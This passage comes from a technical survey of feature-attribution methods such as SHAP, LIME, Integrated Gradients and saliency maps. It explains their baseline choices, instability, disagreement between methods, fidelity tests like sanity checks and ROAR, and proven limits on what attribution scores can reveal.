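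The duplicated feature shows how large the effect can be even when no one is being dishonest. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₂ − 4x₁ return the same output for every real case. The training data therefore can't determine which one a network learns, and the result may be an accident of how training started. Their marginal scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 5), while the conditional scores are (½, ½) for all three. The marginal scores reflect a real difference between the functions, since the third would go badly wrong if the two features ever differed. That is useful to an engineer preparing for such a failure, but it poorly explains why a particular customer got a particular result.

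An exact calculation of conditional scores for d features needs 2ᵈ different conditional distributions, so the analyst has to build a second model of how the features are related, and mistakes in it will affect the explanation. The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists, as Kumar and colleagues prove with a redundant column. For example, suppose a model outputs the product x_A·x_B, where the features are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each feature then scores ½. Adding a column C that always equals B leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the conditional scores become ⅔ for A and ⅙ each for B and C. If B were a protected characteristic such as sex, an auditor could cut its score to a third of its original value by including a duplicate column.

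One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, the redundant C then scores zero. This remedy requires causal knowledge that analysts often lack. Kumar and colleagues, who call the choice between the two kinds of distribution a "catch-22", consider the scores' sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes the more practical approach of matching the distribution to the purpose. It recommends the marginal distribution for explaining the model itself and the conditional distribution for explaining the wider system in which the model works, where impossible combinations of features would be misleading. If the system's causal structure is known, it recommends a third distribution, which predicts how the other features would respond if somebody changed one of them. Sarpong and Commey suggest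 using marginal scores by default for tabular data and discussing conditional scores when the correlation is meaningful. This seems sensible for debugging, but a fairness auditor looking for proxies may need the conditional scores first.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can help a model without containing any information about what the model predicts. Suppose one microphone records a voice and the hum of a machine, x₁ = s + n, and a second records only the hum, x₂ = n. The best model of the voice is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. The second microphone has a coefficient of −1, although its signal is statistically independent of the voice. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

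If the voice is 1 and the hum is 2, the inputs are (3, 2). If both signals also have a mean of 0, marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros both give (3, −2), so the second microphone's score is twice the size of the prediction. Conditional SHAP brings that score closer to 0, but not all the way. If the signals are also normally distributed with equal variance, the best guess of the voice is 1.5 from x₁ alone and 0 from x₂ alone. Averaging over the two orders of adding the inputs gives (1.25, −0.25). The second score is still negative because knowing the hum lowers the guess from 1.5 to 1.

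Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in brain imaging in 2014. Researchers had trained linear models to decode mental states from many sensors, and had assumed that the relevant brain activity occurred at the sensors with large weights. Some of those sensors might only have been cancelling noise. Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with a pattern based on the covariance between each sensor and the model's output. For the two microphones, this pattern is (1, 0). In 2023, Rick Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that many popular attribution methods give on a simple classification problem with two features, one of which is a suppressor. Most methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

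Defenders of attribution can reply that these scores are correct about the model and wrong only as claims about the world. If the second microphone were unplugged, making x₂ 0, the model's output would rise from 1 to 3. The covariance pattern gives x₂ no credit, so it misdescribes what the model uses. It would also give credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature correlated with the output.

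The reply successfully defends the methods' fidelity, but it offers little to people who use a model to learn about its subject. A clinician who sees a high score for a blood measurement may look for a link with the disease where none exists. The score does not distinguish a suppressor from a real sign of illness, so the clinician also has to examine the data, for instance by checking whether the measurement is associated with the disease on its own and whether it becomes useful only alongside another one.

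### Sampling error and unstable scores

LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. SHAP programs often sample both the feature sets or orders and the background cases that fill in absent features.

The smoke detector example shows how quickly this error shrinks. Each detector contributes either 1 or 0, depending on the order, so a single contribution has a standard deviation of ½. An estimate from m random orders has a standard error of ½/√m, which is 0.05 for 100 orders. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders, so reaching 0.005 takes 10,000. Sampling is unnecessary with only two features, but the same square-root rule applies with hundreds.

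Chance affects the rankings more than the scores themselves. The two detectors have identical true scores, but they tie only if each comes first in exactly 50 of the 100 random orders, which happens in about 8% of runs. In the other 92%, one detector ranks above the other only by chance, and a bar chart without error bars would make the difference look real.

Analysts can keep this error small if they check for it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably. For LIME, this took 3,000 altered inputs on two tables of data and about 500 on news sentences. One table had only seven features, so they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 feature sets and got exact values. For the other, which had 20 features, they used a sample of 3,000 sets.

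More samples will not help if the exact scores are unstable. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller feature. Its scores are therefore (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), although the inputs are almost the same and the output is 1 both times. The Shapley values are the same at both inputs. LIME's scores also change with the width of the neighbourhood the analyst chooses, however many samples the program takes.

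### Disagreement between methods

Because attribution involves so many choices, different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution in their work at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign.

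The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used criminal-risk records from COMPAS (a commercial tool for predicting reoffending), German credit applications, news sentences and photographs.

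- For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.
- On news sentences, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

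The measure for news sentences can understate agreement because it requires a word to hold exactly the same position in both lists. If one method put an extra word at the top and otherwise agreed perfectly, the measure would be zero even though the lists shared 10 of their 11 words. The COMPAS comparison of top features can overstate agreement. It uses the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three, so agreement can never fall below 60%. The near-zero correlation for pixels is harder to dismiss, but single pixels are the units people care about least.

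The methods probably disagree mostly because they measure different things, since the checks described above show that sampling error cannot account for much of the disagreement. They can disagree even on a transparent model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 4), the gradient is (3, 1), so x₁ ranks first. Gradient × input gives (3, 4), so x₂ ranks first. If the features are independent with means of 1 and 2, SHAP gives (0, 2), because x₁ is at its mean and contributes nothing to the difference from the average output. Each result is correct for what its method measures. The results on tabular data fit this explanation, as the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, while the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed.

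Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that two explanations of the same prediction can select different features and both be true. She imagines a model that scores film reviews by a simple rule: 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. One true explanation is that only "nice" matters, because the model returned 0.7 as soon as it found that word. Another is that "good" matters too, because it would have kept the score at 0.6 without "nice". The Shapley values match the second explanation, giving 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good".

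Some methods look instead for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that produces the same prediction alone and contains no unnecessary features. Here that set is just "nice". For a review that contains both "nice" and "very good", the two approaches give different results about which words matter more. The minimal set is "very" and "good", but the Shapley value of "nice" (0.367) is far above that of "very" (0.116).

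Neither minimal sufficient subsets nor Shapley values are always enough. Another of Camburu's hypothetical models adds up the opinions in a beer review that praises the appearance and the smell but criticises the taste. The opinions on smell and taste cancel exactly, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only the words about appearance and omits two opinions that the model used. The Shapley values include all three opinions, but they give "taste" only 0.03 and "smell" 0.15, although the model treats the two alike. Camburu concludes that researchers should not test such methods against each other as though every prediction had a single true explanation.

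This does not justify every disagreement. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods have biases of their own. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks whose labels were random. There was nothing to learn, and the models performed at about chance. An unbiased method should therefore have been equally likely to give its highest score to any position in the sequence. The researchers trained each model ten times from different random starting points and applied six attribution methods.

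Scores from the plain gradient depended strongly on position. On sequences of full stops and commas, their distance from an even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. Scores for ModernBERT generally favoured particular positions less than those for BERT, but favoured particular words or punctuation marks more. Another test used a task with real content, in which the models had to recognise statements about causes and did so almost perfectly. The order of three sentences was shuffled so that no position was more informative than another. The preferences were much weaker in this test, though the scores for BERT still favoured the last sentence.

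Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the methods rather than the models, but their evidence only partly supports this. A model trained on random labels can still be more sensitive to its first word than to the rest, and a gradient that showed this would be accurate. Methods also differ on the same model, which shows that the choice of method matters, but they may differ because they measure different things. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others tended to be the most biased. This is partly expected, because a method that spreads its attributions very unevenly will differ from methods that spread them almost evenly. Agreement with most other methods is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

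In practice, people often choose between conflicting attributions by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7%. Many gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as the theory behind a method or how recent it was. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

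*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that the methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the model to suit the explanations, and the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation. Disagreement is also unlikely to disappear, since there are proofs that no method can have every desirable property at once.

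### What analysts can report

Sarpong and Commey suggest investigating a disagreement between two attribution methods in stages. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, since a score for a pixel is not comparable with a score for a patch. The analyst then checks whether the methods share a baseline and a definition of absence, and compares each result with one from a larger sample to estimate the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

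Their July 2026 survey also proposes a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution. The second column below shows how a bank might complete it for an imaginary loan model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Network trained on past loans; predicted probability of default |
| Features and display | 20 columns; scores shown with their signs |
| Baseline | 500 randomly chosen past applicants |
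| Meaning of "absent" | Values from the marginal distribution |
| Path or sampling design | KernelSHAP on random feature sets |
| Mathematical properties | Completeness holds; the scores are estimates of Shapley values |
| Sample size and uncertainty | 3,000 sets, ten repeated runs, a standard error for each score |
| Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the network's weights are randomised |
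| Fidelity or stability | Whether small changes to an application alter the scores |
| Known weaknesses | Income and savings are correlated, so some test inputs are unrealistic |

With this information, another analyst could reproduce the scores and see which question they answer. Camburu likewise asks researchers who introduce a method to state its intended behaviour, strengths and limitations. Both proposals would make hidden choices visible, but a bank could fill in every row and still use a baseline that does not suit the customer's question.

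When several baselines are reasonable, the analyst can calculate the scores under each and report which conclusions hold under all of them. For the row of five pixels, the beetle ranks first under the white, grey and blurred baselines and last under the black one. A reader who sees all four rankings can tell that the beetle's importance depends on whether black suitably represents "nothing there", which is doubtful when the object itself is black.

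## Do attributions reflect what the network computes?

Researchers usually can't check an attribution against the true reasons for a network's output, because they don't know those reasons. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that such a check would require full knowledge of how the network produces its output, which is what people hope to learn from the attribution. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of fidelity, such as whether the scores change when the network does.

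Researchers also disagree about what fidelity requires. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) propose in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that a positive score should mean the output rises with the feature, and that the sizes of the scores should match the sizes of the effects. Even the condition on signs sometimes holds only near the input. Their example is an anomaly detector with one feature x and the output 1/(1 + e^(−x²)), which grows as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so neither sign is right for both changes.

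### Randomising the network

If an attribution depends on what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the attribution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of those labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used Inception, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

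The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which makes the maps look sharper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's.

Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without a trained model. They explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel in this network depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges can stand out even when the weights are random.

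Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result, which six pixels can reproduce. Let the image be (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), with two black pixels and four white ones, and let the model be linear. Suppose the four white pixels have the weights 1, 1, −1, −1 after training and 1, −1, 1, −1 after randomisation. With a black baseline, both methods give these scores:

- trained: (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1)
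- random: (0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1)

The correlation between the two rows is zero, so the methods pass. If the analyst drops the signs, as many heat maps do, both rows become (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the correlation is 1, and the methods fail. The unsigned maps share only the shape of the picture. Similarly, with Inception, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out a bird in the maps after several more blocks of layers had been randomized.

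*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) had already made this point in reply to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs and left out pixels that score zero because of the baseline, Integrated Gradients' scores for the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. They added that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference. Their reply is a good defence of the signed scores, but it does not justify heat maps that discard the signs.

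Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images biased the test against Guided Backprop. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, and even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. The correct map for a trained network could then look like the map for an untrained one. To prevent this, they designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one responds to. In one task, each image combined a photograph that determined the label, such as an espresso, with one that didn't, such as a baboon. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. In another task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the methods highlighted whichever object the network had learned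 to classify.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backprop maps are entirely independent of the network. However, they consist of example maps from a few artificial tasks. On an ordinary photograph of a single object, a Guided Backprop map still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods pass it on a suitable task.

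Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test scores methods. A method that returned new random numbers each time would do extremely well, because its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. They prove a version of this for the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For two patches A and B of the maps, the index contains the factor

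(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, which leaves only C in the numerator. Gradients of deep networks have statistics that resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this explains why some gradient methods score so well.

They also show that randomising only a network's upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no change above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful method has to give that pixel a low score both before and after the randomisation. When they randomised the image classifier VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the maps still showed the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass as irrelevant. This objection is much weaker once the randomisation reaches the first layer, and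 Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed even then.

Neither group of critics disputes that an attribution should depend on the network, and later researchers have mostly modified the test instead of dropping it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces the effect of noise by sampling, and another that avoids comparing maps for similarity. The second version measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

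(complexity for random network − complexity for trained network) / complexity for trained network

If the complexity rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A method that returns pure noise scores about 0, because its maps are equally complex for the trained and random networks, so this version avoids the objection about noise. But it relies on random networks producing more complex maps, which may not hold for every architecture. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied this version to classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

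The original procedure is also still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). *GNN-VIEW* (2026) adapted it to Integrated Gradients on a weather-forecasting network, with five sets of random weights. Most scores were close to zero, which would have inflated a rank correlation, so the researchers used an ordinary correlation. They also compared each map with the input itself, which guards against the problem in the six-pixel example.

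The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. The test is far from sufficient. Tan (2023) observes in *The Generalizability of Explanations* that most outputs that depend on the model would pass, including many that explain nothing. For example, a printout of the network's weights would pass because it would change completely.

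### Shifting the input

Some changes to a network should leave its attributions alone. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant m to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every later step of the calculation stays the same, and so does the prediction. According to this argument, a reliable attribution should not change either.

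Gradient × input scores can change when the inputs are shifted, even if the network is adjusted to keep its output the same. For f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 0), the output is 1 and the scores are (1, 0). If the analyst subtracts 1 from both features, the input becomes (0, −1), and the adjusted network computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3, which is still 1. The scores are now (0, −2), so the first feature's score has dropped to zero and the second feature has a negative score.

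Kindermans and colleagues found the same fault in a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. When they recoded the pixels from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the maps from gradient × input and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation changed, while those from the plain gradient and Guided Backprop stayed identical. The Integrated Gradients map changed with a baseline of zeros but not with a black image as the baseline, because the pixel value for black shifted with the data from 0 to −1. In the two-feature example, the black baseline is (−1, −1) after the shift, so the differences from it are (1, 0) and the scores are (1, 0) again.

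A uniform black baseline did not help when a checkerboard pattern was added instead of the same number everywhere. A hand-drawn cat could even be made to appear in the attribution maps.

For Integrated Gradients, though, the problem is that the analyst mishandled the baseline. The baseline is also an input, and if the analyst adds m to it as well, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) equals x − x′. The scores then stay the same for any constant m, including the checkerboard. After the recoding, a baseline of zeros represented a white image instead of a black one, so the two sets of scores were measured relative to different images. Gradient × input has no baseline to adjust, so its scores can still mislead anyone who recodes the data.

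Tan accepts that the test revealed a flaw in some methods but does not think it can measure how good an explanation is. Guided Backprop's results support that view, since it passes this test but fails Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

### Removing features

The most popular tests of fidelity remove the features with the highest scores and measure how the output changes. A deletion curve plots the output as features are removed, from the highest score to the lowest. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to 0, the correct order gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0, while the reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas under the two curves are 2⅓ and 3⅔, and the smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the top features first, so a larger area is better. Both curves depend only on the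 order of the features, so scores of (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) would give the same result.

The tester also has to replace the missing features with something, which raises the baseline problem again. In the earlier row of five pixels with a black beetle in the centre, painting the beetle black leaves the output at 1, and painting it white lowers the output to 0. Attributions with a black baseline rank the beetle last. These attributions get the best possible deletion curve if the tester blackens pixels and the worst possible one if the tester whitens them.

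Tan reports a more general objection, that a photograph with hundreds of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the network has lost evidence. Binder and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by replacing patches with a blurred copy. In their test, Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop had ranked low in the randomisation test, but neither result is grounds for dismissing the other, because that test uses partly random networks and this one uses altered pictures.

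Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of strange inputs with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They removed the top-ranked pixels from the training images as well, trained new classifiers on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) found that two methods that learn which parts of an image to mask do pass. Accuracy fell steeply as the masks removed more pixels, and both methods also passed the test with random weights.

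A serious drawback of retraining is that the new network may work differently from the one the attribution explains. In the earlier example of a model that uses only x₁ although x₂ duplicates it, scores of (1, 0) correctly describe what the model uses. If the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new network learns to use x₂ and accuracy stays the same, so the correct scores fail the test. With images, the outline of the removed area can also reveal the object. For example, a new network may recognise a ship from a ship-shaped hole in a picture of the sea.

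Real data shows signs of this kind of substitution. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran ROAR with five attribution methods on census and credit-card records. For four of the five methods, accuracy on the census data rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the top 5–10% of features were removed. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks had switched to correlated features.

The five methods were also nearly tied. The reported areas correspond to average accuracies of 78.8% to 80.1% on the census data and 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit-card data, over removals of up to half the features. The original network's accuracy on the credit-card data was 77.4%. Katakam infers that all five methods find comparably important features. But without a random ranking for comparison, the tie could also mean that none of them is much better than random.

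### Networks and data with known answers

Researchers can avoid removing features by building data in which they already know which features matter. Yona and Greenfeld did this with their paired photographs, and Cinà and colleagues did it with passages whose first sentence always contained the answer. Katakam's benchmark, from May 2026, does it with tabular data. Each synthetic dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes, and only five or six of the features affect the label. Each class has its own formula, and the label is the class whose formula gives the largest value after noise is added. One dataset uses weighted sums, another uses a product and curves, such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the last uses interactions, such as x₀x₁ + x₂.

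Katakam trained a small network on each dataset and compared the scores from five methods with "true" scores, calculated by applying gradient × input to the formulas. One of the five, Katakam's own AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output varies most across the training data, then multiplies by the feature's distance from its average. In the table below, each cell gives the rank correlation with the true scores, followed by the share of the total score that went to irrelevant features.

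| Method | Weighted sums | Curves and a product | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |

Spreading credit evenly would give 75% of it to irrelevant features in the first two datasets and 70% in the third, so LIME did only a little better than an even spread on the non-linear tasks. The correlations are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because many of the true scores tie at zero. For the weighted sums, 15 of the 20 do. A method that ranked the five real features perfectly but gave the rest small, unequal scores could reach a correlation of only about 0.76. The limit is lower for the other datasets, where each formula uses between two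 and four features.

A deeper problem is that the benchmark's true scores describe the formulas, not the trained networks. On the two non-linear datasets, the networks matched every training label, including the noisy ones, but classified only 84% to 85% of the test examples correctly. They had probably used irrelevant features to memorise some of the noise, so an attribution that credits those features could be accurate. The labels also don't determine the formulas. If one class has the formula x₁ + x₂ and the other has x₂, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. A network could ignore x₂ and be right every time, but the benchmark would penalise a method that correctly gave x₂ a score of zero.

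AGOP-IxG also has an advantage because both it and the true scores are forms of gradient × input. The results are better evidence that LIME has trouble with non-linear functions than that AGOP-IxG is the most faithful method.

Potyka and colleagues test explanation methods on logistic regression, a model simple enough for its behaviour to be fully known, which avoids the gap between the formula and the network. They report that LIME, SHAP and another method, SILO, can all give unfaithful explanations for this model, although LIME was robust overall. They recommend the plain gradient for smooth models with continuous features.

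This conclusion depends on how Potyka and colleagues define fidelity. SHAP compares each case with the average, so it can correctly give a negative score to a below-average feature with a positive coefficient. Under their definition, that score is wrong because raising the feature would raise the output.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

An explanation method can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups of people. Suppose a simple model fitted to explain a network makes the same decision as the network for 97% of 900 men and 77% of 100 women. It then agrees with the network for 95% of people overall, which is 18 points higher than its agreement for the women.

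Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations match a model's predictions less often for some groups of people than for others in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, covering income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They then explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate (a simple model that imitates the original on all inputs). When LIME explained the law-student network, agreement for the racial group with the worst match was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income network, agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, where no group was more than 2 points below the average, probably because LIME's linear models fit it better.

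SHAP had no gap when it used all the features. Completeness guarantees this even if SHAP divides the credit badly. The gaps grew when the researchers limited LIME or SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. The worst-served group was not always the smallest.

Such gaps can make a model look fairer than it is. If a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a surrogate approves 55% and 45%, the disparity appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this change in disparity always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, which here are −5 points for men and +5 for women.

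Giving more weight to examples that the explanation model got wrong reduced some of the gaps, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Removing information about group membership helped more. With ten hospital features that revealed little about a patient's sex, the accuracy gaps for the global surrogates fell to 0.6 points or less. In a simulation of law-school admissions, decisions were worse for the groups with less faithful explanations, though this cannot show how real admissions officers would behave.

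In this audit, "fidelity" measures only whether the explanation's output matches the model's, not whether the explanation gives the right reasons. Potyka and colleagues describe a lender's model that has learned to give everyone in an ethnic group a low score. If most of the group also have low incomes, a surrogate that uses only income may match the model closely without revealing that the model relies on ethnicity. A large fidelity gap between groups is a clear warning against relying on the average, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that the explanations are equally good.

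### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Each test can go wrong in its own way, so an attribution that fails one may still be faithful. Passing a test is evidence only of the property that the test measures, and none of these tests measures whether the scores are useful to people.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights or labels | The map depends on the network, or is noisy | The map may not reflect what the network learned; dropped signs, simple images or intact lower layers can also cause a failure |
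| Constant shift | The scores do not depend on that change of encoding | The method, or its baseline, is tied to the encoding |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking predicts how the output responds to that kind of edit | The ranking is wrong for that edit, or the edited inputs confuse the network |
| ROAR | The top features carry information that a new network cannot easily replace | The ranking is poor, or other features carry the same information |
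| Known answers | The method recovers the intended answer on that task | The method is wrong, the network learned something else, or the "truth" answers a different question |
| Comparison between groups | The explanation matches the model's outputs about equally well for each group | Average fidelity overstates the quality of the explanations for some people |

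## What can be proved about the limits of attribution methods?

Tests on particular networks cannot rule out that a better attribution method would have passed. But some limits follow from the properties that researchers require of a method, so better software cannot remove them. The main problem appears even with a function of one variable.

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for the only feature in each case. But the slope at the input is +1 for f and −1 for g. If x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g drops to 0.88. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

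### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a general version of this result in 2022. They treat the end task, the question a user wants the explanation to answer, as a choice between two hypotheses. In the example, one hypothesis is that the output rises when x rises slightly, and the other is that it falls. The user picks one after seeing the scores.

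Sensitivity is the probability of picking "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is the probability of picking "falls" when it does fall. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class under consideration. A user who ignores the scores and picks "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1, as they do for any random guess. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of models is moderately rich, then every rule for reading the scores satisfies

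sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so the user has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

The proof needs two models with the same scores and opposite behaviour. With one feature, the functions

s·x + c·x(1 − x)

supply them. Each equals 0 at the baseline and s at the input, so its score is s, but its slope at the input is s − c. The functions f and g are the cases with s = 1 and c = 0 or 2. Whatever the score, some choice of c gives a rising function and another gives a falling one. If a user who sees the score s picks "rises" with probability q, they do so for both functions. Their sensitivity is then at most q and their specificity at most 1 − q.

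With several features, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the way a method divides that total could in principle indicate the slope. Linearity rules this out for models that add up a separate function of each feature, h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ), because a linear method has to add up the scores of the separate terms. Integrated Gradients, for example, gives feature i the score hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ). Replacing f with g in one term reverses the effect of that feature near the input but leaves all n scores unchanged.

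"Moderately rich" means, roughly, that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Linear models are not rich enough, because the score of w·x in the example is w, which is also the slope. Neural networks meet the condition easily. The function

(11/9)·x − (20/9)·max(0, x − 0.9)

needs only one bend, of the kind that a standard hidden unit produces. It rises to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, so its score is also 1 and its slope is −1. Averaging over background data, as SHAP does, does not help if some of those data lie away from the input, since changes to the function there can bring the average to any required value.

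The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not give the error rate for networks that people train in practice. Suppose an engineer knows that in 90% of the models she meets, the output either always rises or always falls as a certain feature increases. For those models, the sign of the score matches the sign of the slope, so she can infer the right direction from the score at least 90% of the time. Her success depends on what she knows about the models as well as on the scores.

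Trained networks sometimes behave like the constructed ones. Inception's score for the fireboat photograph is saturated, so dimming the photograph slightly would barely change it, but a complete method still has to distribute almost the whole score among the pixels. The slope flattens here rather than reversing as it does in the constructed networks, but both effects occur because the network's output bends between the baseline and the input.

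### Spurious features and recourse

Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to the search for spurious features, which a model uses even though they aren't properly related to its task. Suppose a scanner prints a label in the corner of an X-ray, and a network's output depends on the label's brightness x as 4x(1 − x). If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1, the output is 0 at both. The label's score is therefore 0, the same as in a network that ignores the label, even though the slope at the input is −4.

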